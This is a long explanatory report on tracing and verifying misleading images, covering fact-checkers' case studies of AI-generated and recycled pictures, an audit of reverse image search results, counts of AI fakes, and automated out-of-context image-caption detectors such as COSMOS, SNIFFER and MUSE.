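Posting times can help if the platform records them. In April 2026, social media users claimed that Reform had announced a candidate in Harrow, London, with a picture of her in a headscarf, then swapped the picture after a backlash. Full Fact's *No evidence for online claims Reform edited its Harrow candidate announcement* shows that the local party posted the picture without a headscarf at 10:04am on 9 April. The earliest headscarf version Full Fact found was posted at 7:44pm by an account that describes itself as "parody". The times alone are not conclusive, because a party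 could delete an embarrassing first post. But Full Fact also found no sign that the announcement had been changed, and both the candidate and the party said the headscarf picture was fake.

A picture that neither side controls is better still. In February 2026, Matt Goodwin, a Reform candidate, posted a photograph of himself outside a house full of the party's placards. Someone then posted a supposed "before" picture of the house without placards and accused Goodwin of having "photoshopped" them in. Full Fact's *No, Reform UK did not edit an image of a house* compared both pictures with a Google Street View image from June 2025. The door in Goodwin's photograph has the same white handle as the door on Street View. The "before" picture was the edited one, since its door has a smaller window, a different letterbox and a dark handle on the wrong side.

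### Real people in an altered scene

On 29 April 2026, the Scottish National Party (SNP) and its leader, John Swinney, shared a picture of Swinney with supporters under a digital billboard. It had many of the flaws that people look for in generated pictures, including distorted writing on the signs, blurred faces, and bodies that merged into each other. At least two dozen social media users questioned whether it was authentic.

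This picture had no earlier copy, but other people had photographed the same event. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* (2026) compares it with news agency photographs and one by a party press officer. Those photographs show a very similar scene with legible signs and a noticeably darker billboard. The SNP told Full Fact that it had edited its picture quickly because sunlight obscured the billboard, and that the people in it were "100% real". It did not say whether it had used AI.

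The other photographs show that the gathering took place and that supporters with signs were there. Someone who judged the party's picture only by its flaws might have doubted this. The photographs are less useful for working out what the party changed, because pictures taken at different moments and from different positions differ anyway. A camera's exposure setting could explain a darker billboard, though not garbled letters. A checker would need the unedited file to measure the editing.

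AFP examined a picture from the US-Israeli war with Iran in March 2026 that shows a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from a jet. The pilot seems to have four fingers on each hand, and the picture contains a SynthID watermark. A checker who relied on those two signs would have dismissed a real event as a fabrication. AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) reports that a video of the scene had been circulating since 2 March and that satellite imagery confirmed the location. AFP also found an earlier copy on Telegram that was blurry but otherwise identical. Somebody had probably used AI to sharpen a real photograph, and the software invented detail that the original lacked.

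Sharpening or "enhancing" a picture can change what it appears to show. AFP describes an AI-altered picture of a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq; the original shows a much smaller fire. Someone also enhanced a frame from a video of federal agents shooting Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026. Pretti was holding a phone, and some people who saw the enhanced frame mistook the phone for a weapon. Tracing is harder when the source is a video, because an ordinary reverse image search may not have that frame in its index. A checker may have to find the video by other means and look through it for the frame.

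### The recycled picture is itself a fake

The crowd picture that people attached to the Unite the Kingdom march of 16 May 2026 was both reused and made or edited with AI tools, and each fact needed separate evidence. Full Fact found a copy from February, which showed that the picture predated the march, but it could still have been a real photograph of another crowd. The SynthID watermark showed that someone had used Google's AI tools, but a real photograph of the march could also carry the watermark if someone had sharpened it with Google's software, as with the picture of the pilot in Kuwait. Even together, the earlier copy and the watermark do not show whether AI generated the whole picture.

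The checker's next step after finding the earlier copy therefore depends on whether the picture is a photograph. If it is a recycled photograph, the checker should look for the event it really shows, as the users who suggested a Shakira concert tried to do. If a generator made the whole picture, no such event exists, and a checker who assumes that every old picture is a photograph could keep looking indefinitely.

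A similar picture had circulated after an earlier London march, on 13 September 2025. Annie Lab, a fact-checking project at the University of Hong Kong, found in *False* (2025) that an X account had posted it on 31 August, 13 days before the march. The project also used reverse image search to examine the background, which contains a structure resembling the Arc de Triomphe in Paris. The lookalike images the search returned were useful here because they drew attention to a landmark that is not in London.

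Neither finding shows that the picture was AI-generated, since a real photograph of a crowd in Paris would have produced both. Annie Lab concluded that the picture was most likely generated because some of the British flags in it have merged patterns or inconsistent designs. The account that posted it had a history of false claims, but the examples Annie Lab lists are videos with false captions, such as Indonesian students presented as protesters in London. That history was therefore a reason to distrust the caption, but much weaker evidence about how the picture was made.

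### There is no trail

On the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter users shared a picture of black smoke beside a large building and said it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. An account posing as Bloomberg News repeated the claim, as did the Russian state outlet RT, which had more than three million followers. Marcelo (2023) reports in *FACT FOCUS* that the S&P 500, a US share index, briefly fell by 0.3%.

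In *Fact Check*, an article for the news site The Dispatch, Hilditch could not find out where the picture came from. As with any picture of breaking news, the lack of an earlier copy was not evidence that it was fake.

The lack of other pictures was much stronger evidence. Nick Waters, a researcher at Bellingcat, pointed out that nobody else had posted images, videos or eyewitness accounts, according to Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023). In comments published by 9NEWS, a Denver television station, Waters said a bomb in Washington would produce "scores and scores of pictures". This argument gets stronger with time. There might be only one picture online a minute after a real explosion in the middle of a capital city, but it would be very hard to explain why there was still only one view of it an hour later.

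Local officials could answer sooner. The county fire department announced just before 10:30am that there had been no explosion, and Kertscher (2023), in *Fake photo used in claim that the Pentagon was attacked*, cites a *Washington Post* report that the authorities had debunked the claim within 20 minutes. Their statement was enough to show that the picture's claimed context was false, but not how the picture was made, since someone could have attached the same claim to an old photograph of a fire.

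Evidence of origin came from the picture itself. The fence merges into the crowd barriers, and the windows do not match those in online photographs of the Pentagon. Software at Lyu's laboratory also indicated that the picture may have come from a generator. Hive's commercial detector did less well. Thompson (2023), in *Fact Check*, written for Lead Stories, ran two virtually identical copies through it, and it put the likelihood of AI generation at 25.7% for one and 89.5% for the other. Thompson took the higher figure as confirmation that the picture was generated, but there is no clear reason to give it more weight than the lower one. The visible errors were better evidence than either figure.

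Waters's argument depends on witnesses being present. On 3 December 2025, a small earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England, and a picture of a partly collapsed railway bridge in Lancaster began to spread. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, learned of the picture at half past midnight and stopped all traffic over the bridge. At that hour, the absence of other photographs was weak evidence that the picture was fake. According to Abo Marq (2025), in *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates*, engineers inspected the bridge and the line fully reopened at around 2am, but the hoax had delayed 32 trains.

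Earlier pictures of the place could have raised suspicion sooner. One commentator noted that the picture lacked the usual metal fence, and that people who knew the area would question the position of a house. But those details would not have justified running trains over a bridge that might have collapsed. Hendy (2025), the rail minister, says in *Railways*, a written answer to Parliament, that Network Rail treats such a picture like any unconfirmed report from the public. It slows or stops trains and sends staff to look, while checking drivers' reports, cameras and structural sensors. When no earlier copies of a picture can be found and the event it shows would be serious, it makes sense to check the event before the picture.

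### Reputable pages carry the fake

An empty search at least leaves the question open. It can be worse to find the picture on the websites of several national newspapers.

A magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck eastern Afghanistan on 31 August 2025 and killed more than 800 people. MailOnline, the *Daily Express*, the *Mirror* and *The Sun* all used the same two pictures of ruined buildings under a moonlit sky in their reports, and *The Times* used one of them. Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* (2025) concludes that both pictures were very likely made with AI. They contain SynthID watermarks, and Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, thought they were most likely fully AI-generated, but Full Fact allowed that parts of them might show real damage.

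A reverse image search at the time could have found the pictures in the British press, in reports of a real earthquake. That would normally be reassuring, but four of the newspapers credited the pictures only to "X", and *The Times* gave no source. Full Fact traced them as far back as Shamshad News, an Afghan broadcaster that posted them on X within hours of the earthquake, but could not find out where Shamshad had got them.

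The number of outlets matters much less than whether they checked the picture independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newspaper's checks catch a fake half the time and never reject a genuine photograph. If five newspapers each make their own checks, the chance that all five publish a given fake is

$$0.5^5\approx 0.03$$

Suppose five outlets publish a picture after each checks it independently, and each check passes every genuine picture but misses half of fakes. Publication by all five would multiply the odds that the picture is genuine by 32. If they all rely on one such check by a single supplier, the five reports together only double the odds. If nobody checks, the reports add nothing. The search results look the same in all three cases.

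When Full Fact opened the "About this image" tab in Google Lens, it found a note under each picture saying that it was "made with Google AI". A user who looked only at the list of matching pages would have missed this warning.

Corrections do not fully fix search results. All five newspapers removed the pictures from their reports after Full Fact contacted them, although one picture remained for a time as the main image of the *Express* live feed. The *Mirror*, MailOnline and the *Express* added notes, but *The Times* and *The Sun* did not. A correction usually omits the picture, so a later search with a saved copy may not find the correction. The search can still find the picture on foreign news sites that never removed it.

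Picture agencies can spread fakes in the same way, and newspapers have more reason to trust an agency. In March 2026, ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, removed about 1,000 photographs related to Iran because it suspected that AI had altered some of them. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) report in *Fact check* that an Iranian agency called SalamPix supplied the pictures to Abaca Press in France, which passed them to ANP and to three agencies that supplied the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. *Der Spiegel* and the Dutch broadcaster RTL both published AI pictures from this source. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, for which Baig and Kietzmann write, then found that it had used SalamPix pictures too.

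One of the fakes, captioned as Iranian security forces firing on protesters in Tehran on 8 January 2026, shows a gunman in black. An agency caption like this, with a place and an exact date, helped to authenticate the 1997 photograph of Trump and Epstein, but its reliability depends on who supplied it. German media law generally lets outlets rely on agency material, and Deutsche Welle receives about 140,000 agency pictures a day, so few editors will have checked where the caption came from. When several agencies list the same picture, they may all be repeating what one supplier told them. A checker has to follow the credits back to a photographer or to another record of the event.

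### What each case depends on

| Picture | Condition | What tracing achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Co in Portugal | The maker's post is public and discloses how the picture was made | Exposes the fake, if the disclosure is credible |
| Pochin's supporters | The unedited photograph is online, and other evidence confirms which version is the original | Shows what someone changed |
| SNP billboard | Other people photographed the same scene | Confirms the event but not the extent of the editing |
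| London crowd, May 2026 | Someone posted the picture before the event in the caption | Proves reuse but not origin |
| Pentagon explosion | The picture has no known history | Nothing, so the checker has to investigate the event |
| Afghanistan earthquake | Trusted outlets published the picture without tracing its source | Gives false confirmation unless the checker looks for the outlets' source |

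## How often does a reverse image search lead to the truth?

Fact-checkers' articles show that tracing an image can expose a fake, but not how often an ordinary search does, because fact-checkers have little reason to write about a search that found nothing useful. Lin and colleagues measured this for Google's reverse image search by repeating the same searches for two weeks and classifying the pages in the results.

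The researchers collected misleading pictures from eleven American fact-checking sites. On seven days between 19 August and 1 September 2024, they visited every site late in the evening and saved the pictures it had debunked that day. Removing duplicates and low-resolution pictures left 95. Three virtual machines, in the western, central and eastern United States, submitted each picture to Google 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 15 days after the fact check appeared. The machines used no Google account and kept no cookies, which limited personalisation. The searches produced 34,486 results.

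Three of the researchers then classified the linked pages. A page counted as relevant if it contained the picture and dealt with the same issue as the fact check. Relevant pages debunked the false claim, repeated it, or did neither, such as a post in which someone only asked whether a picture was real.

| Share of results | Visual matches | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Debunks the claim | 7.7% | 27.7% |
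| Repeats the claim | 10.9% | 37.2% |
| Relevant, but does neither | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Irrelevant | 78.9% | 32.1% |

Switching from visual to exact matches removes most of the irrelevant pages, but both lists still have about three debunking pages for every four that repeat the claim.

The order of the results helps a little. The top exact match debunked the claim in 41.7% of cases and repeated it in 37.1%. From the second position down, repetition was more common, and at the tenth only 17.4% of results debunked the claim. Among visual matches, too, debunking was more common than repetition only in the first position. The fourth visual match, which is easy to see because it starts the second row, repeated the false claim 31.5% of the time.

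These figures probably understate what a trained fact-checker would learn from the same pages. If the picture is a recycled photograph, the best evidence is often an old news report with the right caption. If that report doesn't mention the new false claim, the coding rules would class it as irrelevant or, at best, as "other" information. This may be why almost a third of the exact matches counted as irrelevant.

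### A score for the whole page

To combine relevance, accuracy and rank, Lin and colleagues gave each results page a quality score:

$$Q=\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{n}x_r\,(n-r+1)}{n(n+1)/2}$$

Here *n* is the number of results and *r* is a result's rank. The value of *x* is 10 for a page that debunks the claim, −10 for one that repeats it and 0 for anything else. Weights run from *n* for the top result to 1 for the last.

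Take an invented page with four results. The first debunks the claim, the second repeats it, the third is irrelevant and the fourth repeats it again:

$$Q=\frac{10\times4-10\times3+0\times2-10\times1}{10}=0$$

The debunk at the top exactly offsets the two repetitions below it. If the first and last results were swapped, the score would fall to −6.

In the paper's printed formula, the weights add up to the denominator, so the score is a weighted average of numbers between −10 and 10 and must stay within that range. The paper nevertheless gives a range of −12 to 12 for visual-match pages. It also appears to have swapped the values of *n* for the two kinds of page. Neither slip changes whether a page scores above or below zero.

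The average was −0.31 for visual-match pages and −0.59 for exact-match pages, so both leaned slightly towards the false claim. If rank made no difference, the shares in the table would give −0.32 and −0.95. Google's ranking therefore improved the average somewhat for exact-match pages and barely changed it for visual-match pages.

### Why AI-generated pictures scored higher

Lin and colleagues expected searches for AI-generated pictures to give the worst results, because such pictures often have no real counterpart for the engine to find. They gave the best:

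| Average score | Visual matches | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 3.25 | 2.17 |
| Manipulated | −0.28 | 0.49 |
| Out of context | −0.76 | −1.78 |

The paper suggests two explanations. AI-generated pictures may have a distinctive look that makes them easier for people and algorithms to identify, and fact-checkers may watch for them closely and so publish more about them. The second is more convincing because image matching doesn't test for signs of AI generation. A strange-looking picture would do better in the results mainly because more people had written about it.

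Dufour and colleagues surveyed fact checks and counted how many dealt with each picture, a measure they call the "Hype Index". For AI-generated pictures, the index rose sharply in early 2023, around the time the picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket spread, and by the end of that year it had fallen back to about the level of other doctored pictures. If attention per picture has stayed low while the number of fakes has grown, searches for AI-generated pictures may no longer work as well as they did in the audit.

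The scoring also works against out-of-context photographs, because an old page that gives a photograph's true origin can score zero even though it would settle the matter for a reader.

A bigger problem is the sample. The paper does not say how many of the 95 pictures were AI-generated, but its averages allow an estimate. Let *a*, *m* and *c* be the shares of AI-generated, manipulated and out-of-context pictures. The scores of the three types have to average out to the overall scores:

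$$\begin{aligned}a+m+c&=1\\3.25a-0.28m-0.76c&=-0.31\\2.17a+0.49m-1.78c&=-0.59\end{aligned}$$

In the solution, *a* is about 0.06, or six pictures. The standard errors in the paper's regression imply about five. With so few pictures, one or two famous fakes could account for much of the result. One of the paper's examples of an AI-generated picture is a false endorsement of Donald Trump by Taylor Swift, the kind of story that many newsrooms cover.

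In the regression, which controlled for topic, day and location, AI-generated pictures scored 3.8 points higher than out-of-context ones on visual-match pages, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.0 to 5.6. The gap on exact-match pages was nearly as large, at 3.65 points, but the interval runs from about −1.1 to 8.4, so only the visual-match difference is statistically significant. Exact-match scores varied too much between pictures for half a dozen examples to show whether that gap is real.

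Even a large and certain difference would not show that reverse image search detects fabrication. Every picture in the audit came from a published fact check, and the searches began a day later, so at least one page with the correct verdict was already online. The audit measures how well Google finds existing verdicts, so it doesn't show how well a search would work for a generated picture that nobody has checked.

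### The data void

A data void is a period or subject for which a search engine has little reliable material to return. Lin and colleagues take the term from a 2018 report by Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd. When a false picture first appears, the only pages that contain it may be the ones spreading it. In that case, no result can score above zero, and every page that repeats the claim pushes the score below zero.

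The audit started too late to observe that stage, but it may have caught the end of it. The average score of exact-match pages rose from day 1 to day 5 and then fell until day 15. The regression fits a smooth curve to this, in which the score on day *t* changes as

$$0.251t-0.015t^2$$

The curve peaks at 0.251/(2 × 0.015), or a little over eight days. Lin and colleagues place the peak for both kinds of page at seven to ten days after the fact check. They attribute the rise to the time it takes for other debunking pages to appear.

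The researchers attribute the later fall to people who keep posting the picture after fact-checkers have stopped covering it. Old posts also rarely change. When the researchers repeatedly saved 274 of the linked pages over the 15 days, only ten changed. One gained a "misleading" label, and the other nine could no longer be opened.

Timing had little effect. On the fitted curve, the exact-match score at its peak is only about 0.8 points better than on day 1, and most of that gain is gone by day 15. Scores varied more between pictures, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. So once a picture has a published fact check, waiting a week matters much less than how widely other sites have covered the picture. Waiting for the first fact check could matter much more, but the audit cannot show how much.

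Community Notes, the system through which X users add corrections to misleading posts, provides some evidence on how long the void lasts. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured the time between a post and its first proposed note. The median was 11.7 hours for AI-generated pictures, compared with 9.4 hours for real pictures with false captions and 8.5 hours for edited ones. A proposed note is published only if raters who usually disagree reach a consensus on it, which happened for only about 30% of the posts with AI-generated pictures.

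AI-generated pictures also get more attention than most. Their share of the 1% of posts with the most likes, reposts and replies was on average 1.56 times their usual share. Many people will therefore see such a picture, and some will search for it, before anyone has published a correction. Searching that early may do harm, because looking up false stories online can make people more likely to believe them, as Aslett and colleagues found in work cited by Lin and colleagues.

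### Searches that fact-checkers don't report

The survey by Dufour and colleagues covers a much longer period than the audit. Its 83 raters noted whether a fact check mentioned a reverse image search and whether the search succeeded. The two figures are almost equal, which would mean that nearly every search worked. Dufour and colleagues suspect a "file-drawer effect", in which fact-checkers leave failed searches out of their articles. The audit makes that suspicion more plausible, because a tool whose results so often repeat false claims is unlikely to succeed nearly every time. Published fact checks therefore can't supply a success rate for the method.

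Fact-checkers who debunk a doctored picture often print the unaltered original beside it, but this became less common over time, and the decline became steeper in 2023 as AI-generated pictures spread. Dufour and colleagues think AI may explain part of the decline. They argue that a generated picture has no earlier version, so reverse image searches are "not useful for finding originals".

A picture that comes wholly from a generator has no original, if "original" means an unaltered photograph. But the survey's category of AI images also includes partly generated pictures, which can have one. Full Fact could compare the altered picture of Sarah Pochin's supporters with the politician's own photograph. A search can also lead to the person who made a wholly generated picture, as it did with the fake of Zaldy Co in Portugal. The Jerusalem Post reports that researchers studying fakes about the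 conflict between Iran and Israel could often identify them through a watermark, a detection tool or a reverse search for an earlier source. The newspaper does not report how many cases each method solved, or how many of the fakes exposed by searches were AI-generated. Still, anyone who decided not to search because AI images are said to have no original would miss some fakes that are easy to expose.

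### How common are AI-generated pictures now?

By November 2023, when Dufour and colleagues' data ended, fact checks covered AI-generated pictures nearly as often as conventionally edited ones, but much less often than pictures in a false context, which take no editing skill to produce. Newer counts show growth in AI-generated pictures, but the size of the increase varies between counts.

Chrysidis and colleagues made the most detailed count of pictures. They matched Community Notes up to January 2026 with their posts, which gave 66,135 pairs of a note and a post with a misleading picture. The picture was real but the caption false in 60.2% of the pairs, the picture was edited in 23.3%, and it was AI-generated in 16.3%. The dataset has 1,524 AI-generated pictures from 2023 and 5,520 from 2025. Since the percentages cover the whole period, the current AI share is probably above 16.3%.

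Software assigned these labels. According to the supplement to *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), 73.7% of the picture and video entries contained no telltale phrase such as "old photo" or "AI-generated", so a language model alone classified them. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91% of the labels marking pictures as AI-generated. The dataset also omits posts that X or their authors had deleted, which is a larger source of uncertainty because those posts may have included a different mix of fakes.

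Later figures from Community Notes will be harder to interpret. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that the bots' topics and languages reflect how their operators set them up. A rise in notes about AI-generated pictures could therefore mean only that someone had built a bot to look for them.

Every month, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) asks fact-checking organisations in Europe how many of their articles concern AI-generated or AI-altered content, including video. The share rose from 12% in October 2025 (EDMO, *AI-Generated Disinformation Hits a New Record in October as Information Integrity Crumbles*, 2025) to 17% in February 2026 (EDMO, 2026). It rose because the total number of fact checks fell from 1,722 to 1,253, while the number about AI content barely changed, from 210 to 211.

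The number of AI cases reached 252 in December, according to EDMO (2026). The share then fell in April and May and rose again in June and July, according to *IA volta a ser muito utilizada para desinformar* (2026), an article by the Portuguese public broadcaster RTP. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) reports a share of 15% for June, which again comes to 210 articles. Such a steady number may reflect how many AI cases fact-checkers have time for more than how many are circulating.

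Two other recent studies support the idea that AI fakes are increasing, but neither measures their share of all fakes. O'Leary (2026), in *What's the harm?*, calls AI fakes a fast-growing share of what fact-checkers investigate, but the study it presents, by Full Fact and the University of Westminster, covered 112 items, all of them AI content. Agência Brasil (2026) reports on a survey of 1,294 fact checks by the Brazilian agency Lupa, in which 81.2% of the AI cases dated from January 2024 or later.

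The share of fakes that are AI-generated also depends on the event. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* says AI content was a small fraction of the misleading claims and recycled pictures early in the war between Israel and Hamas. In the study The Jerusalem Post describes, about a fifth of the fakes were AI-generated. EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) lists the five false stories that circulated most widely in Europe in September 2026. One consisted of AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet, and another mixed AI-generated and other misleading content about Ukrainian conscription. EDMO describes the other three only as misleading.

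## How do automated out-of-context detectors work, and what do they take for granted?

A reverse image search returns pages, and someone still has to read them and decide whether they agree with the caption. Out-of-context detectors automate that step. Most take a picture and a caption and give a yes-or-no answer on whether the two belong together.

Researchers built these detectors for real photographs with false captions, which are still very common. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) cites a count from 49 fact-checking organisations in which these were the largest category of visual misinformation in 2026, ahead of manipulated pictures and AI-generated pictures, which were counted as separate categories.

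### Two captions for one picture

In *COSMOS*, Aneja, Bregler and Nießner (2021) presented what they call the first automated method for detecting out-of-context images. The method takes one picture and two captions that have appeared with it.

Two captions can differ without either being false. One may describe a politician in the foreground and the other a damaged bridge in the background. COSMOS therefore flags a picture only if both captions describe the same part of it but mean different things.

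An object detector first draws boxes around up to ten objects in the picture. One network converts the contents of each box into a list of 300 numbers, *b*, and another converts the caption into a list of the same length, *c*. The score for a picture and a caption is the score of the box that fits the caption best:

$$S(I,C)=\max_i\, b_i\cdot c$$

Aneja and colleagues trained the networks on about 160,000 news pictures, with no labels marking misused pictures. The networks learned to score each picture's own caption higher, by a margin, than a random caption from elsewhere. To make this easier, software first replaced names with general words such as "person" and "location".

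To judge a new case, COSMOS picks the best box for each caption and measures how far the two boxes overlap. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. A separate language model rates how similar the captions are in meaning, from 0 to 1. The picture counts as out of context if

$$\mathrm{IoU}(B_1,B_2)>0.5\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{similarity}(C_1,C_2)<0.5$$

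The test set had 1,700 pictures from news sites and the fact-checking site Snopes, half of them out of context. COSMOS classified 85% correctly, compared with 77% for a language model that compared only the captions. A later paper, *Detecting Out-of-Context Image-Caption Pairs in News* (Moholdt, Khan and Dang-Nguyen, 2023), gives a lower COSMOS baseline of 81.9% and cites a method that raised it to 85.6% by testing whether the captions contradict each other.

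COSMOS does not determine which caption is false, or whether both are. If two posts make the same false claim about a photograph, their captions are similar, so COSMOS does not flag the picture. It would probably also fail to flag two captions that differ only in the year, because a general similarity measure gives little weight to a single number. Someone also has to find the second caption before COSMOS can compare the two.

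### False pairs made from real news

A detector that works with one caption needs many labelled examples, and collecting real cases by hand is slow. Several teams had made false examples by swapping the names in true captions, but this leaves traces in the text. Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, trained a model only on the names in one such dataset. It scored 96% on a test involving outdoor places, compared with 76% for the dataset's original system, which also used the pictures. *NepOOC-M* (2026), which introduces a Nepali-English test set, reports a related problem, that the text alone often reveals the answer because of how the benchmark was built.

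Luo and colleagues instead left the pictures and captions unaltered and changed only the pairing. They used a collection of news photographs from the *Guardian*, the BBC, *USA Today* and the *Washington Post*. For each captioned photograph, software looked for a second photograph that could plausibly go with the same caption. The caption with its original photograph is a true pair, and the caption with the second photograph is a false one.

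The software chose the second photograph in one of four ways. It looked for the photograph that best fitted the caption, one with a similar caption, another of the same person in a different context, or one of a similar scene. For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami, three of these methods found photographs of a flood in New York, the president of a Japanese company and a highway in Chile destroyed by an earthquake.

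The dataset has several safeguards against easy answers. The two photographs must be at least 30 days apart, and their original captions may not share any names, except when the software is matching a person. Every caption appears once in a true pair and once in a false one, so the text alone doesn't show whether a pair is true. Luo and colleagues also filtered the pairs with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture fits a text, until CLIP scored the true photograph higher only half the time.

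Most later work uses a balanced subset with 71,072 training pairs, 7,024 for validation and 7,264 for testing. After further training for the task, CLIP classified 60% of the test pairs correctly, or 66% with more training data. People did no better, averaging 65.6% on a sample of 200 pairs. They accepted 96.2% of the true pairs but caught only 35.0% of the false ones. They were told not to use a search engine, and Luo and colleagues expected that searching would have helped.

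### Searching in both directions

*Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking* (Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz, 2021) added a search step. The method uses the picture to find text and the caption to find other pictures, then compares the caption with the text it found and the original picture with the pictures it found.

In an invented example, a newspaper photographer takes a picture in November 2019 of firefighters steering a boat along a flooded shopping street in the town of Tarnford. In February 2026, someone posts it with the caption "Firefighters rescue residents as floods hit Melbridge, February 2026".

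The method first runs a reverse image search through a Google service, which returns up to 20 results and a list of "entities", words that Google associates with the picture. A program opens each page, finds the copy of the picture by its web address or with a perceptual hash, and saves the caption and the page title. It discards pages whose titles are not in English. For the flood picture, suppose it saves three pieces of text:

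| Retrieved text | Source | Match score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Firefighters steer a boat along Tarnford High Street, November 2019" | Caption in a regional newspaper | 2 | 0.67 |
| "Tarnford floods, one year on" | Title of a news page | 1 | 0.24 |
| "How to prepare your home for a flood" | Title of an insurer's page | 0 | 0.09 |

The method then searches for the caption's words and saves up to ten pictures. Here they show Melbridge in February 2026, with brown water around a church and a car park. They serve as examples of what pictures of the claimed event look like, so they do not need to include the picture in question.

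A neural network called the Consistency-Checking Network next compares the post with this evidence. For text, *q* stands for the caption, and each retrieved item *j* has two learned lists of numbers, *a* for matching and *c* for content. The network computes

$$p_j=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot a_j}}{\sum_k e^{\,q\cdot a_k}},\qquad o=q+\sum_j p_j\,c_j$$

The product of *q* and *a* is the match score in the table, and *p* is the weight. The newspaper caption gets two thirds of the total weight because it is closest in subject to the post, even though the two contradict each other. The network does the same for the entities, and makes two similar comparisons between the pictures, one based on objects and one on scenes. Each piece of retrieved text also has a marker that shows whether it shares a name with the post's caption. "Tarnford" and "Melbridge" do not match, so the marker is off.

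A classifier combines these four results with CLIP's comparison of the picture and the caption to estimate the probability that the pair is false. CLIP would score the flood post as a close match, because the picture does show firefighters and a flood. But the retrieved text points to another town and year, and the Melbridge pictures show different streets. The classifier might return 0.93, which makes the verdict "falsified". A fact-checker can then see why by looking at the newspaper caption, the item with the largest weight.

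The network has learned from examples what the evidence for false pairs tends to look like, but it has no rule that 2019 and 2026 are different years. If the 2019 flood had also been in Melbridge, the names would match, the retrieved pictures might show the same street, and only the year would be wrong. The network could easily accept that caption. NewsCLIPpings provides little training on such cases because, except in pairs matched by person, the true and false captions for a photograph never share a name.

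On the NewsCLIPpings test set, the method was right 84.7% of the time, against 66.1% for CLIP without evidence. In a simpler version of the network, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 62.5% without the retrieved pictures and to 57.4% without the retrieved captions. The evidence also helped eight workers, who averaged 81% accuracy on 100 pairs, about the same as the network on those pairs. On average, they found 12.3% of the pairs hard to verify, in some cases because the image search had not found the picture.

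Half the test pairs are false, which is far from true of ordinary news. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that a detector in real use could flag many true pairs for this reason. The network caught 84.8% of the false pairs and accepted 84.5% of the true ones. If only 5% of pairs were false, the share of flagged pairs that really were false would be

$$\frac{0.05\times0.848}{0.05\times0.848+0.95\times0.155}\approx0.22$$

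Nearly four out of five alarms would be mistakes.

### A verdict with an explanation

With so many false alarms, a probability alone is not much use to an editor. SNIFFER adds a written reason. Qi, Yan and colleagues (2024) built it by training InstructBLIP, a general model that takes pictures and text, in two stages.

The first stage used captioned news photographs to teach the model to name people and places instead of writing "a man" or "a building". The second used false pairs from NewsCLIPpings, with explanations that GPT-4 wrote without access to the photographs. For each pair, GPT-4 received the photograph's true caption, the false caption and a short machine-written description of the picture, and had to name one element, such as the person or the place, on which they disagreed. This produced 35,536 explanations, and Qi and colleagues added an equal number of true pairs.

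SNIFFER makes two checks on each new pair of picture and caption. The internal check compares the two, using a Google service that lists people and things in the picture. The external check runs a reverse image search and compares the caption with the text of the pages it finds. A language model then uses both results to write the verdict. In one case, the caption named the British politician Nick Clegg and two colleagues. SNIFFER identified the tennis player Tim Henman in the photograph, and the retrieved pages were about the funeral of another player, Elena Baltacha. GPT-4V, OpenAI's general model at the time, had accepted the caption.

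Qi and colleagues tested versions of the system with parts missing:

| Version | All pairs | False pairs caught | True pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP without further training | 47.4% | 4.6% | 90.3% |
| After training on false pairs | 82.5% | 75.3% | 89.7% |
| Both training stages and Google's list | 88.2% | 84.9% | 94.0% |
| Web evidence only | 84.5% | 92.9% | 76.0% |
| Full SNIFFER | 88.4% | 86.9% | 91.8% |

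Some of these figures must be slightly wrong. Half of the pairs are false, so the overall accuracy should be the average of the other two columns, which is a little over 89% for the third and fifth rows.

Most of SNIFFER's accuracy comes from recognising who and what is in the picture. Web search adds surprisingly little to the full system, just 0.2 points. Fewer than 60% of the image-caption pairs had any retrieved evidence, and for true pairs the search often missed the relevant page. A detector that relied on web evidence alone would therefore reject almost a quarter of true captions.

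The explanations are persuasive. Ten people judged 20 pairs before and after reading the explanations, and they changed their minds in 87% of the cases where they had first believed the caption. But all 20 pairs were false, so the test cannot show whether a fluent explanation of a wrong verdict would be just as persuasive.

The effect may not last either. Jaidka and colleagues turned SNIFFER's checks into a scripted chatbot dialogue, run by a different language model, and tested it on about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Of three kinds of correction, the chatbot most improved people's immediate ability to tell true claims from false ones, though the improvement was small. The advantage was gone a week later, without the chatbot.

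### Better scores and unfamiliar news

Test scores kept rising, but it is less clear that the detectors got better at checking facts. *Similarity over Factuality* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much simpler detector called MUSE. It uses CLIP to compute six similarity scores between the picture, the caption, one retrieved picture and one retrieved text, then feeds them to a small standard classifier. MUSE scored 90.0% on NewsCLIPpings, higher than SNIFFER. One version still did well after training on only 710 examples, so the pattern it had to learn must be simple.

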